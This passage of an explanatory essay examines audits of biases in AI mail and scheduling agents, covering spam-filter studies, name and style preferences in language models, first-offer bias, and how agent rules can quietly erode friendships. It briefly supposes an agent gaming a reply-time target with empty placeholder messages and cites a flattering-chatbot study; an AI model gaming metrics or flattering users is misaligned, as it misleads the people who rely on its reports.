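A provider can detect much smaller preferences than Dana can. Distinguishing a same-day reply rate of 51 percent from one of 50 percent takes about 39,000 messages from each group. Dana receives 25,000 messages a year, but 800 users like her would together receive enough in a day. A one-point gap would hardly matter to her, but across millions of mailboxes it would delay many replies to the same group of people.

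Using 100,000 prompts, Eloundou and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers to users with female-sounding names used simpler language in 52.1 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no difference. If every comparison had a clear winner, a user would need about 4,400 pairs to have a good chance of detecting a difference this small. People may also be unable to notice it, since another language model made the comparisons and its judgments of simplicity only moderately matched those of human raters.

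The provider also has the exact model, hidden instructions and live memory, which Dana's replay would probably lack. Before an update, it could run the old and new versions on the same pairs of messages and compare the results. With users' permission, it could do this on copies of their real mail, without acting on any of the test decisions. Eloundou and colleagues limited this kind of intrusion by removing personal details from the private chats and having a language model do most of the reading.

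Pooled results could still miss a preference in Dana's mailbox. If half of all agents have learned to favor large clients and the other half small ones, the average will show no preference. The provider could give each user a button that replays her last few hundred messages with the senders' names changed and lists the pairs that the agent handled differently. Dana would have her 12 pairs in a few minutes and could read them to decide whether she minded the differences.

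## What preferences have audits found?

Nobody appears to have published an audit of whom current personal agents favor when they sort mail, draft replies or arrange meetings. The evidence comes from related tasks, in which spam filters sorted campaign mail and language models chose between job applicants, advertisements or offers. The spam study is closest to Dana's situation because it used mail from real senders and counted the messages that never reached the inbox.

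### Campaign mail in three spam filters

During the 2020 US election, several candidates complained that email services were filtering out their campaign mail. Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) tested this claim in *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*. They opened 102 accounts, 34 each on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and signed them up for mail from both presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates. From July through November, the accounts received 318,108 emails.

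In the 66 accounts the researchers left untouched, Gmail sent 67.6 percent of Republican campaign emails to spam and 8.2 percent of Democratic ones. Outlook and Yahoo sent a larger share of Democratic emails to spam. Outlook's rates were 95.8 percent for Democrats and 75.4 percent for Republicans, and Yahoo's rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democrats.

The parties may write different kinds of email, so these gaps don't prove that the filters reacted to party. To account for this, the researchers paired Republican emails with Democratic ones that were similar in length, number of links, use of capital letters and other features. In separate comparisons, they matched emails by topic. Gmail's gap stayed above 40 points in every comparison.

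But the pairing didn't account for a sender's history, such as how many people had reported its earlier mail as spam, and a filter that ignored politics could still react to that history. Gmail tended to send a larger share of a party's mail to spam in weeks when that party sent more, which fits this explanation. Iqbal and colleagues acknowledged that the filters may have learned from voters who marked campaign mail as spam, and they saw no reason to think the companies had created the bias deliberately.

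In the other 36 accounts, the researchers behaved like users. They read all the mail in some accounts, and in others they repeatedly moved everything from the inbox to spam or from spam to the inbox. Reading made almost no difference, but moving mail changed Gmail's behavior considerably.

| Gmail accounts | Democratic mail sent to spam | Republican mail sent to spam | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 8.2% | 67.6% | 59.4 points |
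| After moving inbox mail to spam five times | 54.2% | 83.9% | 29.7 points |
| After moving spam to the inbox five times | 0% | 5.3% | 5.3 points |

The researchers tried each kind of marking on only four Gmail accounts, but the changes were large. A Gmail user could therefore remove most of the bias from her own mailbox, but only by opening the spam folder and moving out messages she didn't know she had received. In Outlook and Yahoo, moving mail out of spam had little effect, and the gaps widened slightly.

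### Google's reply and the regulators

Google says Gmail's filters use signals such as spam reports and sender behavior, regardless of politics (Outlook Business, *FTC Chairman Accuses Gmail of “Partisan Filtering,” puts Google on Notice*). After Republicans complained, the company asked the Federal Election Commission to allow a program that would exempt campaign mail from some automatic filtering and leave more of the sorting to users. Three Republican commissioners and one Democrat approved it (Doyle, *Google Can Alter Spam Filter for Political Emails, FEC Decides*).

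The complaints continued on August 28, 2025, when Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote to Google's parent company, Alphabet. He cited a press report that Gmail had been flagging Republican fundraising emails as dangerous while delivering similar ones from Democrats, and warned that this might violate consumer protection law. The letter didn't announce an investigation, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). A federal judge and the Federal Election Commission had rejected earlier complaints, according to Ars Technica, as quoted in Slashdot's *FTC Claims Gmail Filtering Republican Emails Threatens 'American Freedoms'*.

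Experts who track spam worldwide told Krebs on Security (2025) that filters blocked more mail from WinRed, a Republican fundraising platform, than from ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart, because WinRed's sending methods had become much more like a spammer's.

So Republican mail could go to spam far more often even if Gmail's filter ignored party. The right fix depends on the cause. Dana's agent, for example, might archive more mail from small clients because they often send invoices and personal messages from the same address. In that case, telling it to ignore the address might help, while telling it to treat small clients fairly might change nothing.

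### Names and other signs of identity

Many audits of language models involve hiring. Some of the older ones found that models favored women and minorities, while others found that models penalized minority applicants. In *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were more likely to say yes to requests from younger people, women and African Americans when the prompt stated those characteristics.

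A study of newer models found much smaller differences. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, job applications, credit files and descriptions of emergency patients that differed only in the person's name. The models rated each case, made a yes-or-no decision, and ranked cases in groups of four. They found no significant difference in any of the study's 36 planned comparisons after correcting for the number of tests. In hiring, the models shortlisted about 56 percent of applicants, and the rates for Black-sounding and White-sounding names differed by 0.2 percentage points.

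The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their names. Being listed first moved a candidate up by about 0.11 places on average, which is small but about twice the largest effect of a name. The estimates are too imprecise to be sure that order mattered more.

These results are reassuring about ratings, but less so about scheduling. The models could rank candidates equally, and they always did when the applications were identical apart from the names. Dana's agent has to choose when two clients want the same hour, and AlDahoul and colleagues found clear preferences in forced choices like this.

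A name is also only one sign of who someone is. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a study by Tonneau and colleagues that used 14.8 million prompts. Different signs of the same group changed the models' answers in different ways, and the choice of sign could even reverse the direction of the apparent bias. Dana's agent could pass a test that used names and still react to dialect or to a mention of a place of worship.

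The amount of bias also depends on the model. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested eleven models on police dispatch, a task that resembles ranking mail by urgency, and varied race, gender and religious appearance. The average effect was 8.1 times as large in the most biased model as in the least biased. Models from DeepSeek and Anthropic showed the largest effects, while Grok and Llama were among the four with the smallest. A good result for one company's agent is therefore weak evidence about another's.

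Bias can also appear in a model's tone, even when it answers everyone. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) gave GPT-4 and a LLaMA model 30 prompts for each of eight identities that differed in age, gender or nationality. Neither model refused anyone, but the warmth of their advice varied with the user's identity. Both models are old. The study also varied the person asking for help, whereas Dana would want to know how her agent writes to her correspondents.

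An agent might also make assumptions about the person it represents. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 play people of different races, genders and political views in everyday situations. Twenty of the situations offered a choice between formal and informal communication, such as using a childcare center's online portal or texting the provider. Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal option 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent for White, Black and Asian characters. An agent that made similar assumptions might send a casual text when its user would have preferred a formal letter.

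Alexander and colleagues found 506 situations in which the groups behaved differently. They searched for such cases and rewrote situations that showed no difference, so the number doesn't indicate how common the problem is. They also asked 500 people which cases most needed review. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look too fearful, while another found it realistic. When Dana reviews her agent's decisions, she could likewise overlook a bias because it matches her expectations.

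### Do models prefer text written by AI?

*AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models favor things that another language model has described. The researchers collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five models write their own versions. The models then chose between what were presented as two different products, papers or films, one with a human description and one with an AI description. Both descriptions were of the same item, and the researchers showed each pair in both orders.

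They also asked 13 research assistants to choose, without telling them who had written each description. The table shows how often each group picked the one by GPT-4.

| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

People also sometimes preferred the AI text, so some of it may have been better, but the models preferred it more strongly, especially for products. When GPT-3.5 wrote the descriptions, the gap was smaller for papers and disappeared for films. The human comparison is rough because few people took part. The models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are also several generations old.

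It is unclear what the models were responding to. The descriptions didn't say who had written them, and *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (Yu, 2025) questions whether the models recognized AI authorship at all. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed the data to test whether each model especially favored its own writing. On average, a model chose its own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected, which could easily be chance. The models seem to have preferred a similar style, regardless of which model wrote the text.

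Newer models also respond to style, though less when they have other information. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored cover letters written by eleven AI models on a ten-point scale. When the evaluators saw only the letter, letters by the most favored writer gained an average of 0.45 points. When they also saw the applicant's CV, the largest advantage fell to 0.12. Even so, in the worst combination of models, about two of 25 well-qualified candidates lost their places because of which AI wrote their letters.

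Pagan and colleagues compared AI writers only with one another, so their study doesn't show how people who write their own letters would fare. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) included 2,245 human-written résumés. According to Pagan and colleagues' summary of its results, models preferred résumés they had written to the human versions 67 to 82 percent of the time.

*Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026) found that people's emails varied widely in tone, while those written by language models were mostly formal and empathetic. When a model rewrote a person's email, it became more formal and empathetic too, which probably helped change some of the decisions that depended on the emails.

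Dana's client of nine years writes his own emails, which ramble. Suppose he and another client email her with the same doubts about a project, but the other client has a chatbot write a neat paragraph with the question at the top. Dana's agent might show her the chatbot's email and archive the long-time client's. That would be partly reasonable, since a clear question is easier to answer. But if the agent also favored the polished style itself, people who write their own mail would be at a disadvantage for no good reason. To avoid that, they would have to pay for a good AI writer, a cost Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax".

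The results with CVs suggest that the agent would rely less on style if it knew more about the sender. Dana could check with a paired test, having a chatbot rewrite old client emails without adding or removing facts. She should make sure the rewriting doesn't turn a hint into a request, or she would be testing clarity as well as style.

### The first offer wins

When agents deal with other agents, the speed of a reply can matter more than its content. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for restaurants or contractors and businesses' agents made offers. A customer's agent was supposed to find a business that met every requirement at the lowest price. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

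All the models strongly favored the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues estimate that this made responding quickly 10 to 30 times as advantageous as making a better offer. *SocialReasoning-Bench*, a later report also from Microsoft, puts the highest rate of accepting the first offer at 93 percent.

When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was using minimal reasoning and might have done better with more. Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

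These models are now old, and a newer one may compare offers more carefully, but researchers still have to check whether it does. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of booking agents, draws conclusions about a model's other preferences only after confirming that the model isn't just taking the first offer.

Suppose Dana asks her agent to arrange a call with one of three designers. One designer's agent proposes Tuesday at four within seconds. The other two designers reply themselves before lunch, and one offers Wednesday morning, which Dana would have preferred. If her agent has already accepted Tuesday, it has favored the designer with the fastest software. She can prevent this by telling it to collect replies until five o'clock and then compare them. She could check whether it follows this instruction by looking at how often the first person to reply gets the meeting.

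### When one side has a better agent

An agent can also get its user a poor deal by giving in too easily. *SocialReasoning-Bench* tested this by having an agent arrange a meeting with another person's agent. Each side had a private score for every time slot, and the best times for one were the worst for the other. Among the times when both were free, the agent got 0 for booking the other side's favorite, 1 for booking its own user's favorite, and a result in between for the rest.

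The researchers tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. All four almost always booked the meeting, but on average they agreed to times below the midpoint, closer to what the other side wanted. Explicitly telling GPT-5.4 to look after its user's interests raised its score by 0.21. Real meetings are usually easier to schedule, because many time slots suit both people. Microsoft also points out that its score ignores relationships, and that pushing hard for the best time could be a mistake with an important client.

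The Microsoft test always used the same model on the other side. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes an experiment on what happens when one side has a stronger agent. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that 69 Anthropic employees, each with a $100 budget, let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings for a week in December 2025. Some had Claude Opus 4.5 and others had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, according to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*.

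People with the stronger model got better prices. AI Insight Log, in *Anthropic’s AI‑Powered Marketplace*, puts the difference at about $4 per item. People with the weaker model generally didn't notice they were doing worse. They couldn't see what price another agent would have negotiated.

The stronger agent's advantage is less clear when the two sides are arranging a meeting. In CalBench, the scheduling test by Zou and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took on 0.43 points of avoidable disruption to its user's calendar per game when commitments differed in importance, compared with 0.24 for Llama 4 Maverick, an older and generally weaker model. Part of the difference may come from the meetings Llama failed to book, since those added no disruption.

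Like the employees with the weaker agent, Dana wouldn't see what a better agent could have got her. She could rate the free hours in her week before the agent starts, then compare her ratings with the times it agreed to. If large clients with sophisticated agents keep getting her best hours, her agent may be favoring them, or their agents may be better at bargaining. Either way, it would help if her agent offered everyone the same three times.

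### What carries over to a mail agent

The effect of order is the most likely to carry over to mail agents, which constantly handle messages and requests in some order. It appeared with old and new models, in both lists of job candidates and markets. Its size could vary widely, though. Coming earlier might move an option up only a tenth of a place in a ranking, or it might make an offer win because the agent ignores every later one.

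A preference for polished writing could also affect mail, but the percentages from product descriptions shouldn't be applied to Dana's clients. Her agent may have notes on a client who has worked with her for nine years, while the models Laurito and colleagues tested had only the item descriptions. That extra information might reduce the effect of style, as the CVs did, or introduce a different bias if the notes are wrong.

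The lack of name bias in newer models is encouraging, but it doesn't show that any particular agent is unbiased. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts and mostly switched off reasoning. The models also had no memory of the applicants, whereas a personal agent deals with the same people repeatedly.

The inbox experiment by Zaman and colleagues is the closest test of how a recent model sorts mail. It measured the effect of a hidden instruction, so it can't show whom an agent would favor without one. To audit drafting, a provider could borrow a method from *Who Gets Which Message?* (2026), which compares the formality of messages a model writes to men and to women.

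A direct audit wouldn't have to be expensive. Using 34 accounts, as Iqbal and colleagues did for each service, would cost $680 a month with OpenAI's dots, at $20 each. Researchers could connect each dot to a new mailbox and write to it as invented clients. Unlike in the spam study, they could send exactly the same email from two different people. They would need to correspond for a few months first so that the agents could build up notes about the clients. Then they could see whose messages the agents showed, whose they answered, and who got the Thursday slot.

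## Why are rules that shape relationships hard to audit?

An audit with invented clients could show whose messages an agent answers first, but not how slow answers affect a friendship, because no one has a real friendship with an invented client. Each reply that Dana's agent drafts or delays may slightly change how a real friend or client sees her, and her mailbox contains no record of the change.

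### What tone, AI help and silence do

Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, had 219 pairs of online workers discuss a policy question by text for about seven minutes. They gave some participants suggested replies (short ready-made answers like those in Gmail) without telling their partners. About one message in seven was a suggested reply. Because the researchers chose at random who got the suggestions, they could estimate the effect of using them. When people used more suggested replies, their partners rated them as more cooperative and felt closer to them.

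By contrast, the more people *thought* their partner was using suggested replies, the less cooperative they rated that partner, whether or not the partner was using them. Their guesses were only slightly better than chance. The link between suspicion and lower ratings is a correlation, so some people may have disliked their partner first and then decided that a machine was writing. In another experiment, with 291 pairs, negative suggestions made conversations more negative than Google's suggestions did. A provider that changes the tone of an agent's drafts could therefore change the tone of many conversations.

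People rarely suspect AI unless something prompts them to. In *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, Zhu and Molnar (2025) asked 647 Americans to imagine getting an email, such as a thank-you from a close friend, and to rate the sender. Participants told that a chatbot had written the whole message rated the sender 1.69 standard deviations lower than those told that the sender had written it, a very large gap. Participants told nothing about AI rated the sender as highly as those told that the sender had written the message.

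Another group learned that either a human or a chatbot could have written the message. On the researchers' scale, the average rating was 0.39 for a human writer, −0.94 for a chatbot and 0.13 for this uncertain group. The uncertain group's rating was about a fifth of the way from the human's to the chatbot's, as if people put the chance of AI at one in five. Yet 46 percent of the participants had used a chatbot for a message in the previous two weeks. According to Dolan (2026), in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*, a second experiment with 654 people had the same result, and heavy users of AI were no more suspicious than anyone else.

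People may also treat an unfriendly message as weaker evidence about its sender when they know AI helped write it. Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, ran two studies with 399 people, who imagined receiving messages such as an apology or an accusation. In one study, participants rated how likely a warm person and a cold person would be to write the message. The researchers divided the warm rating by the sum of the two, so ratings of 8 and 2 would give 0.8. A score of 0.5 would mean the message revealed nothing about the sender. A label saying that AI had helped moved the scores for both apologies and accusations closer to 0.5.

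Newer experiments suggest a less even effect. WEMU's *U-M study finds people trust AI hostility more than positivity* (2026) describes two University of Michigan experiments with more than 1,000 people. Participants doubted AI-written gratitude and friendliness but considered AI-written anger just as authentic as a person's. The earlier and newer findings can both be true, since an angry message may seem authentic and still reveal little about the sender's character. For Dana, the Michigan result would mean a friend who suspected AI would doubt her agent's warm drafts but accept its cold ones as authentic.

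The reaction may have more to do with effort than with AI. Bingjie Liu and colleagues gave 208 people scenarios in which a close friend had help maintaining the friendship. According to Ohio State University's *Liu Published in the Journal of Social and Personal Relationships* (2023), participants judged the friend's effort similarly and were similarly satisfied with the friendship whether the help came from another person or from AI. The review *Human 2.0?* likewise concludes that people mainly object to the sender handing over the personal effort.

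An agent that delays a message can do harm without writing anything. In Kalman and Rafaeli's *Online Pauses and Silence* (2011), 55 business students in Israel imagined emailing a question to a job candidate they had interviewed. The candidate answered after a day, answered after two weeks, or still had not answered after more than a month. Among students with a clear opinion, 57 percent would recommend him if he answered after a day, compared with 19 percent if he had not answered.

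Silence hurt candidates most when they had made a good impression. Their average evaluation fell from 5.27 to 3.44 on a seven-point scale, while students thought only a little worse of unimpressive candidates who didn't reply. So if Dana's agent doesn't reply, the people who think most highly of her may be the most disappointed. But Kalman and Rafaeli also cite an experiment in which people judged a delay more leniently when it came from a high-status partner.

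### Evidence from real relationships

Nearly all of these studies used strangers or imagined people, and there is much less research on real relationships. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) reports interviews with 26 people who had asked AI what to say to others in their lives. About half reported little or no effect on their relationships, and one said of hers that "at least it hasn't made it worse." The other half said AI had helped, for example by teaching them to pick up on hints. Those who found it helpful tended to use it less over time, so the amount of use would have been a misleading measure of the tool's success.

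*SpeakSoftly* (2026) tested an AI tool that steps in when couples argue by text. Thirty-one people tried it in simulated arguments, but only seven couples used it in real ones. The researchers let these couples bypass the tool whenever an argument felt too sensitive or private. That was considerate, but it means the study may have missed the arguments that mattered most.

The largest study that followed people over time was about chatbots that give advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner et al., 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks. By the end of the three weeks, users of a flattering chatbot were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social interactions.

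| Study | Participants | What they did | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hohenstein and colleagues | 219 pairs, then 291 | Chatted for six or seven minutes | Strangers |
| Zhu and Molnar | 647, then 654 | Judged the sender of one message | Imagined |
| Khadpe and colleagues | 399 | Judged one message or its sender | Imagined |
| Liu and colleagues | 208 | Judged a friend who had help | Imagined |
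| Kalman and Rafaeli | 55 | Judged a job candidate | Imagined |
| *From Content to Strategy* | 26 | Gave interviews | Real, one side |
| *SpeakSoftly* | 7 couples | Used the tool in arguments | Real, both sides |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 3,075 in five studies | Talked to chatbots, for up to three weeks | Real, one side |

None of these studies followed a friendship for a year while an agent handled one friend's mail. The experiments make it plausible that tone and delay matter, but they can't show how much Dana's agent is changing her friendships.

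### One rule through Dana's year

In January, Dana tells her agent to answer clients within two hours and friends when time allows. She runs a business, so the rule is sensible. One of those friends is Ruth, whom she has known since university and who writes about once a week. The figures below are invented.

| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails from Ruth | 12 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
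| Dana's median reply time | 1 day | 3 days | 6 days | 9 days |
| Ruth's rank among 150 correspondents | 20 | 41 | 78 | 118 |
| Times the agent broke the rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In late March, several clients have deadlines, and the agent holds Ruth's email about a new flat for four days, as Dana would have done. Dana then replies and Ruth writes back, but at this slower pace they exchange fewer emails each month, even though neither woman feels any differently yet. The agent ranks people partly by how often they write, so it moves Ruth down. Her next email appears lower in the morning summary, and Dana reaches it later.

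By July the agent has saved a note that Ruth is an occasional contact who rarely needs a quick answer. The note is accurate, partly because of the agent's own actions. In September Ruth has a health scare and tells another friend about it. Her last email of the year is a birthday greeting, and the agent drafts a cheerful thank-you.

Dana could read every line of the log without finding an error, because the agent never answered a client late and no delay can break a rule worded "when time allows".

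The size of such a decline depends on how large a drop each earlier drop causes. Suppose the busy weeks in March lead Ruth to write 10 percent less, and each drop makes the agent delay her emails enough to cause another drop 60 percent as large. The drops are then 10, 6, 3.6 and so on, which add up to 10 / (1 − 0.6), or 25 percent of her original rate. If each drop caused another 88 percent as large, the total would be about 83 percent, which is how much Ruth's emails fell between the first quarter and the last. If each drop caused another of the same size, Ruth would eventually stop writing.

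Researchers know little about what happens when AI changes people's messages and those changes affect who talks to whom. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) points out that earlier work mostly studied people who were already talking to each other.

### Why Dana can't tell what the rule did

The number of emails Ruth sent each month fell by about one every quarter, which was hard to notice because friends often go quiet for a few weeks. By the time the pattern was clear, the provider had probably updated the model and Dana had probably changed her instructions, so she couldn't be sure which version of the agent had started the decline.

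Dana also can't rerun the year with a different rule to see how her friendship with Ruth would have changed. She could compare Ruth with her other friends, but she has perhaps a dozen, too few to detect any but a very large effect. Those friends also differ in ways that matter more than an agent's delays. One may have moved abroad, and another may never have liked email.

An agent's treatment of a correspondent can both affect and reflect how often that person writes. Perhaps Ruth wrote less because she started a demanding job in April. In that case the agent was right to treat her as a less frequent correspondent, and Dana's slower replies may even have been a relief. The log would contain the same entries either way. A paired test wouldn't show which explanation is correct, because it replays only one decision.

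Even a complete history of the friendship wouldn't tell Dana how soon the agent should have brought her Ruth's email. People can usually agree on whether an email is a newsletter, but they would find it much harder to agree on how long a friend's email can wait. Tatum (2021), in *Student Evaluations of Instructor Email Response Speed*, found that students thought better of instructors who answered faster than expected than of those who answered slower. In spoken conversation, though, a silence that embarrasses strangers may not bother friends, according to *Long gaps between turns are awkward for strangers but not for friends*. Ruth might be happy to wait a week for an answer about a film but hurt to wait a day for one about her health. Tom's Guide warns that a dot may detect that someone is waiting but miss the nuances of the relationship.

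Asking Dana what she wants may not settle the question, because her wishes may have changed over the year too. Every morning the agent has put clients at the top of her summary. If in December she lists the people who matter most to her, she may leave Ruth out because she has hardly thought about her since summer. The agent would then appear to be doing what Dana wants. This effect is a guess, though related research makes it credible. Ibrahim and colleagues found that a chatbot could, within three weeks, change how satisfied people were with their social lives. *Tailored to you* (2026), another study that followed people over time, found that seeking advice from AI can influence how willing people say they are to seek it from other people.

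Ruth has the other half of the evidence, because only she knows whether she noticed the delays, what she made of them, and whom she turned to instead. Bustle's *Is ChatGPT Ruining Your Friendships?* gives an example of damage that one person's message log can miss. On the anniversary of her grandmother's death, a woman named Ella received a text from Robyn, her best friend of more than 20 years, that sounded to her as if AI had written it. She replied, "Thank you for your kind words," and about a week later took the text as a sign to let the friendship go. Any log on Robyn's side would have contained a kind message and a polite answer. Ella had felt let down by Robyn before that text, and she never confirmed that AI wrote it, so even she couldn't say how much the AI mattered.

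In group conversations, the evidence is even more spread out. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes Liv, an agent that one of its authors built over two weeks. It argues that an agent in a group chat changes how the group shares information and gets along, and does so before anyone involved can describe the change. Most of the people affected didn't set up the agent and have no access to its settings or records.

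### Rewarding what is easy to measure

Dana can count how many clients got an answer within two hours, but she can't measure whether Ruth still feels like a friend. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard economic account of what happens when someone has to do two jobs and an employer can measure only one of them.

They use the example of paying teachers according to their students' test scores. A teacher is supposed to teach basic skills, which tests measure fairly well, and also to encourage curiosity, which they don't. In a simple version of the model, the teacher earns

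*w* = *αx* + *β*

where *x* is the measured result, *α* is the bonus for each point, and *β* is a fixed wage. The teacher's effort costs her the same whichever job she spends it on. If she moves an hour from encouraging curiosity to drilling for the test, she works no harder and earns more. The bonus therefore draws effort away from curiosity as well as encouraging her to work. If the school cares enough about both jobs, it may do best to set *α* to zero and pay a fixed wage, even though it has a perfectly good measure of test scores.

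The rule shifts Dana's attention toward clients in much the same way that the bonus shifts the teacher's effort toward the test. Her agent gets no bonus and could draft a reply to Ruth in seconds, but Dana's attention is limited to 20 messages a day. If clients with a two-hour deadline take up 18 of those places, only two are left for everyone else. If Dana or the provider then adjusts the agent to answer even more clients on time, friends will probably lose those two places as well.

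A measure can also reward behavior that only looks like success. Baskin's *In Nobel Prize lecture, lessons for managing employee incentives* reports that Holmström mentioned employees of the bank Wells Fargo who created fake accounts because they earned bonuses for the number of accounts they opened. Similarly, an agent could meet the two-hour target by sending every client a line saying that Dana will look into it, but the clients would still be waiting for an answer.

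The theory suggests two remedies. One is to weaken the incentive. If Dana changed "within two hours" to "by the end of the next working day", few clients would mind, and the agent would have more freedom to show her Ruth's email first. The other is to divide the work so that one person does the easily measured jobs and another does the rest. Dana could let the agent handle invoices and meeting times while she answers her friends herself.

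Many people already seem to want a division like this. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) analyzed 2,156 written answers about what people wanted from AI agents. About 77 percent of the answers about scheduling appointments mentioned letting the AI do it alone, while 92 percent of those about emotional distress mentioned AI that would assist or work with the person. The distress was the respondents' own, so these answers are only a rough guide to how they would want an agent to treat a friend's email. Dana would also have trouble classifying the former client who wrote to her about his divorce.

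### Habits or priorities

Perhaps the agent treated Ruth as it did because Dana had always replied to her after everyone else. A system that learns from Dana's behavior would copy that habit. Whether it should do so depends on how well the habit reflects what Dana wants.

Habits are worth trusting because they reflect thousands of real decisions and require no extra time from Dana. People also claim priorities they don't hold. If asked to rank the people in her life, Dana might put a cousin near the top out of duty, then resent an agent that kept bringing her his emails.

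But people's replies are a poor measure of what matters to them. Kalman and Rafaeli describe a survey of university staff and students by Dabbish and colleagues. Respondents considered messages from people they worked with more important, but were less likely to answer them. Dana might also put off answering Ruth's emails because they matter to her, saving them for Sunday, when she can write properly. An agent that looked only at the delay would mistake this for indifference.

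Some people dislike the habits an agent would learn from them. Before Siegler gave his inbox to three agents, he emptied it every day by "snoozing" most of his mail, which hides a message and brings it back later. He calls the practice untenable and thinks he was probably spending more time managing email than answering it. An agent trained on that history would have learned to postpone nearly everything, when he wanted it to do what he had been failing to do.

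The agent would do better to follow the priorities Dana would endorse after seeing her habits. It can copy her habits with newsletters and receipts, where little is at stake. With people she knows, it should show her the pattern before adopting it as a rule. For example, it could tell her in June that she now takes three days to answer Ruth, compared with one in the winter, and ask whether she wants that to continue. If she says yes, the agent has her consent, which it would not get by inferring her wishes from the delay.

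This standard still has a weakness, because the agent influences what Dana will endorse. By December, nine days may seem normal to her. She should therefore write down early on what she wants, and reread it later before she looks at the agent's figures.

### Four remedies

Nobody appears to have tested the following remedies with a mail agent, so their value is a matter of judgment.

Dana could ask for a summary of her contact with each person, since averages across a mailbox can mislead. *Applying NLP to iMessages* (2025) found that one very active group chat distorted a participant's response times. A monthly summary would cause false alarms. If Ruth normally writes four emails a month, she would send one or none in about 9 percent of months by chance. With a dozen friends like her, Dana would get roughly one false alarm a month. Three-month totals are more reliable. A fall from 12 emails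 to five or fewer would happen by chance only about 2 percent of the time, so a quarterly comparison would have flagged Ruth at the end of September. Real emails arrive in bursts, which would make false alarms somewhat more common than these estimates.

The summary should also include silences that are unusual for a relationship. Kalman, Ravid and colleagues (2007), in *Pauses and Response Latencies*, found that at most 4 percent of replies took more than ten times the responders' average delay. If Dana used to answer Ruth in a day, an email that has waited more than ten days deserves a warning. But the software must keep comparing with the original one-day figure. If it recalculated Dana's usual delay every quarter, it would compare a nine-day wait with a six-day average, and the warning would never appear. Dana could also start sending Ruth two quick lines just to improve her reply time,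 which is the multitask problem again.

Dana would probably do better to list the people she wants to stay close to. She could name, say, a dozen and tell the agent to show her everything they write on the day it arrives, and never to answer them for her. If they send 40 emails a month between them, reading them all would take her 20 minutes. This instruction would replace "when time allows" with a rule specific enough for Dana to check in a few minutes, by comparing the list with the archive. *Social Media Clones* (2025) cites a similar proposal by Hwang and colleagues for "user-defined red lines" when AI represents people socially.

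The list does nothing for people who aren't on it. Dana might forget to include someone in January, and a new acquaintance who could have become a friend would start at the bottom. She might also see Ruth's email because of the list and still not answer it. She should review the list twice a year and keep the old versions so that she can see who has dropped off and ask herself why.

Dana could also spend a week without the agent every few months. She would sort all 500 messages herself while the agent recorded what it would have done. This would take about 200 minutes that the agent normally saves her, but she would learn where her choices differ from the agent's and catch up on what people have been writing to her. She might be unusually attentive that week because she would know it was a test.

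One week would reveal almost nothing about the agent's effect on Ruth. Doctors sometimes test a drug on a single patient by alternating it with a placebo, but this works only if the drug's effect wears off between rounds. If Ruth has spent nine months getting used to slow replies, one prompt reply from Dana won't get her writing weekly again.

Dana can get the other half of the evidence only by asking Ruth. Ruth's answer may still be unreliable, since Ella's polite reply to Robyn gave no hint of what she thought. Dana also has to decide whether to mention the agent. The penalty Zhu and Molnar measured applied when people learned that AI had written a message, and Ruth might start wondering about every warm email from the past year. But if Dana conceals the agent, Ruth can't connect it with anything she noticed, and she may feel worse if she finds out later. A phone call in which Dana admits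 she has been slow to write and has had software sorting her mail would probably get a better answer than a questionnaire. But the call would also be their first real conversation in months, so Dana couldn't use what followed to judge the agent's rule.

### Are people any easier to audit?

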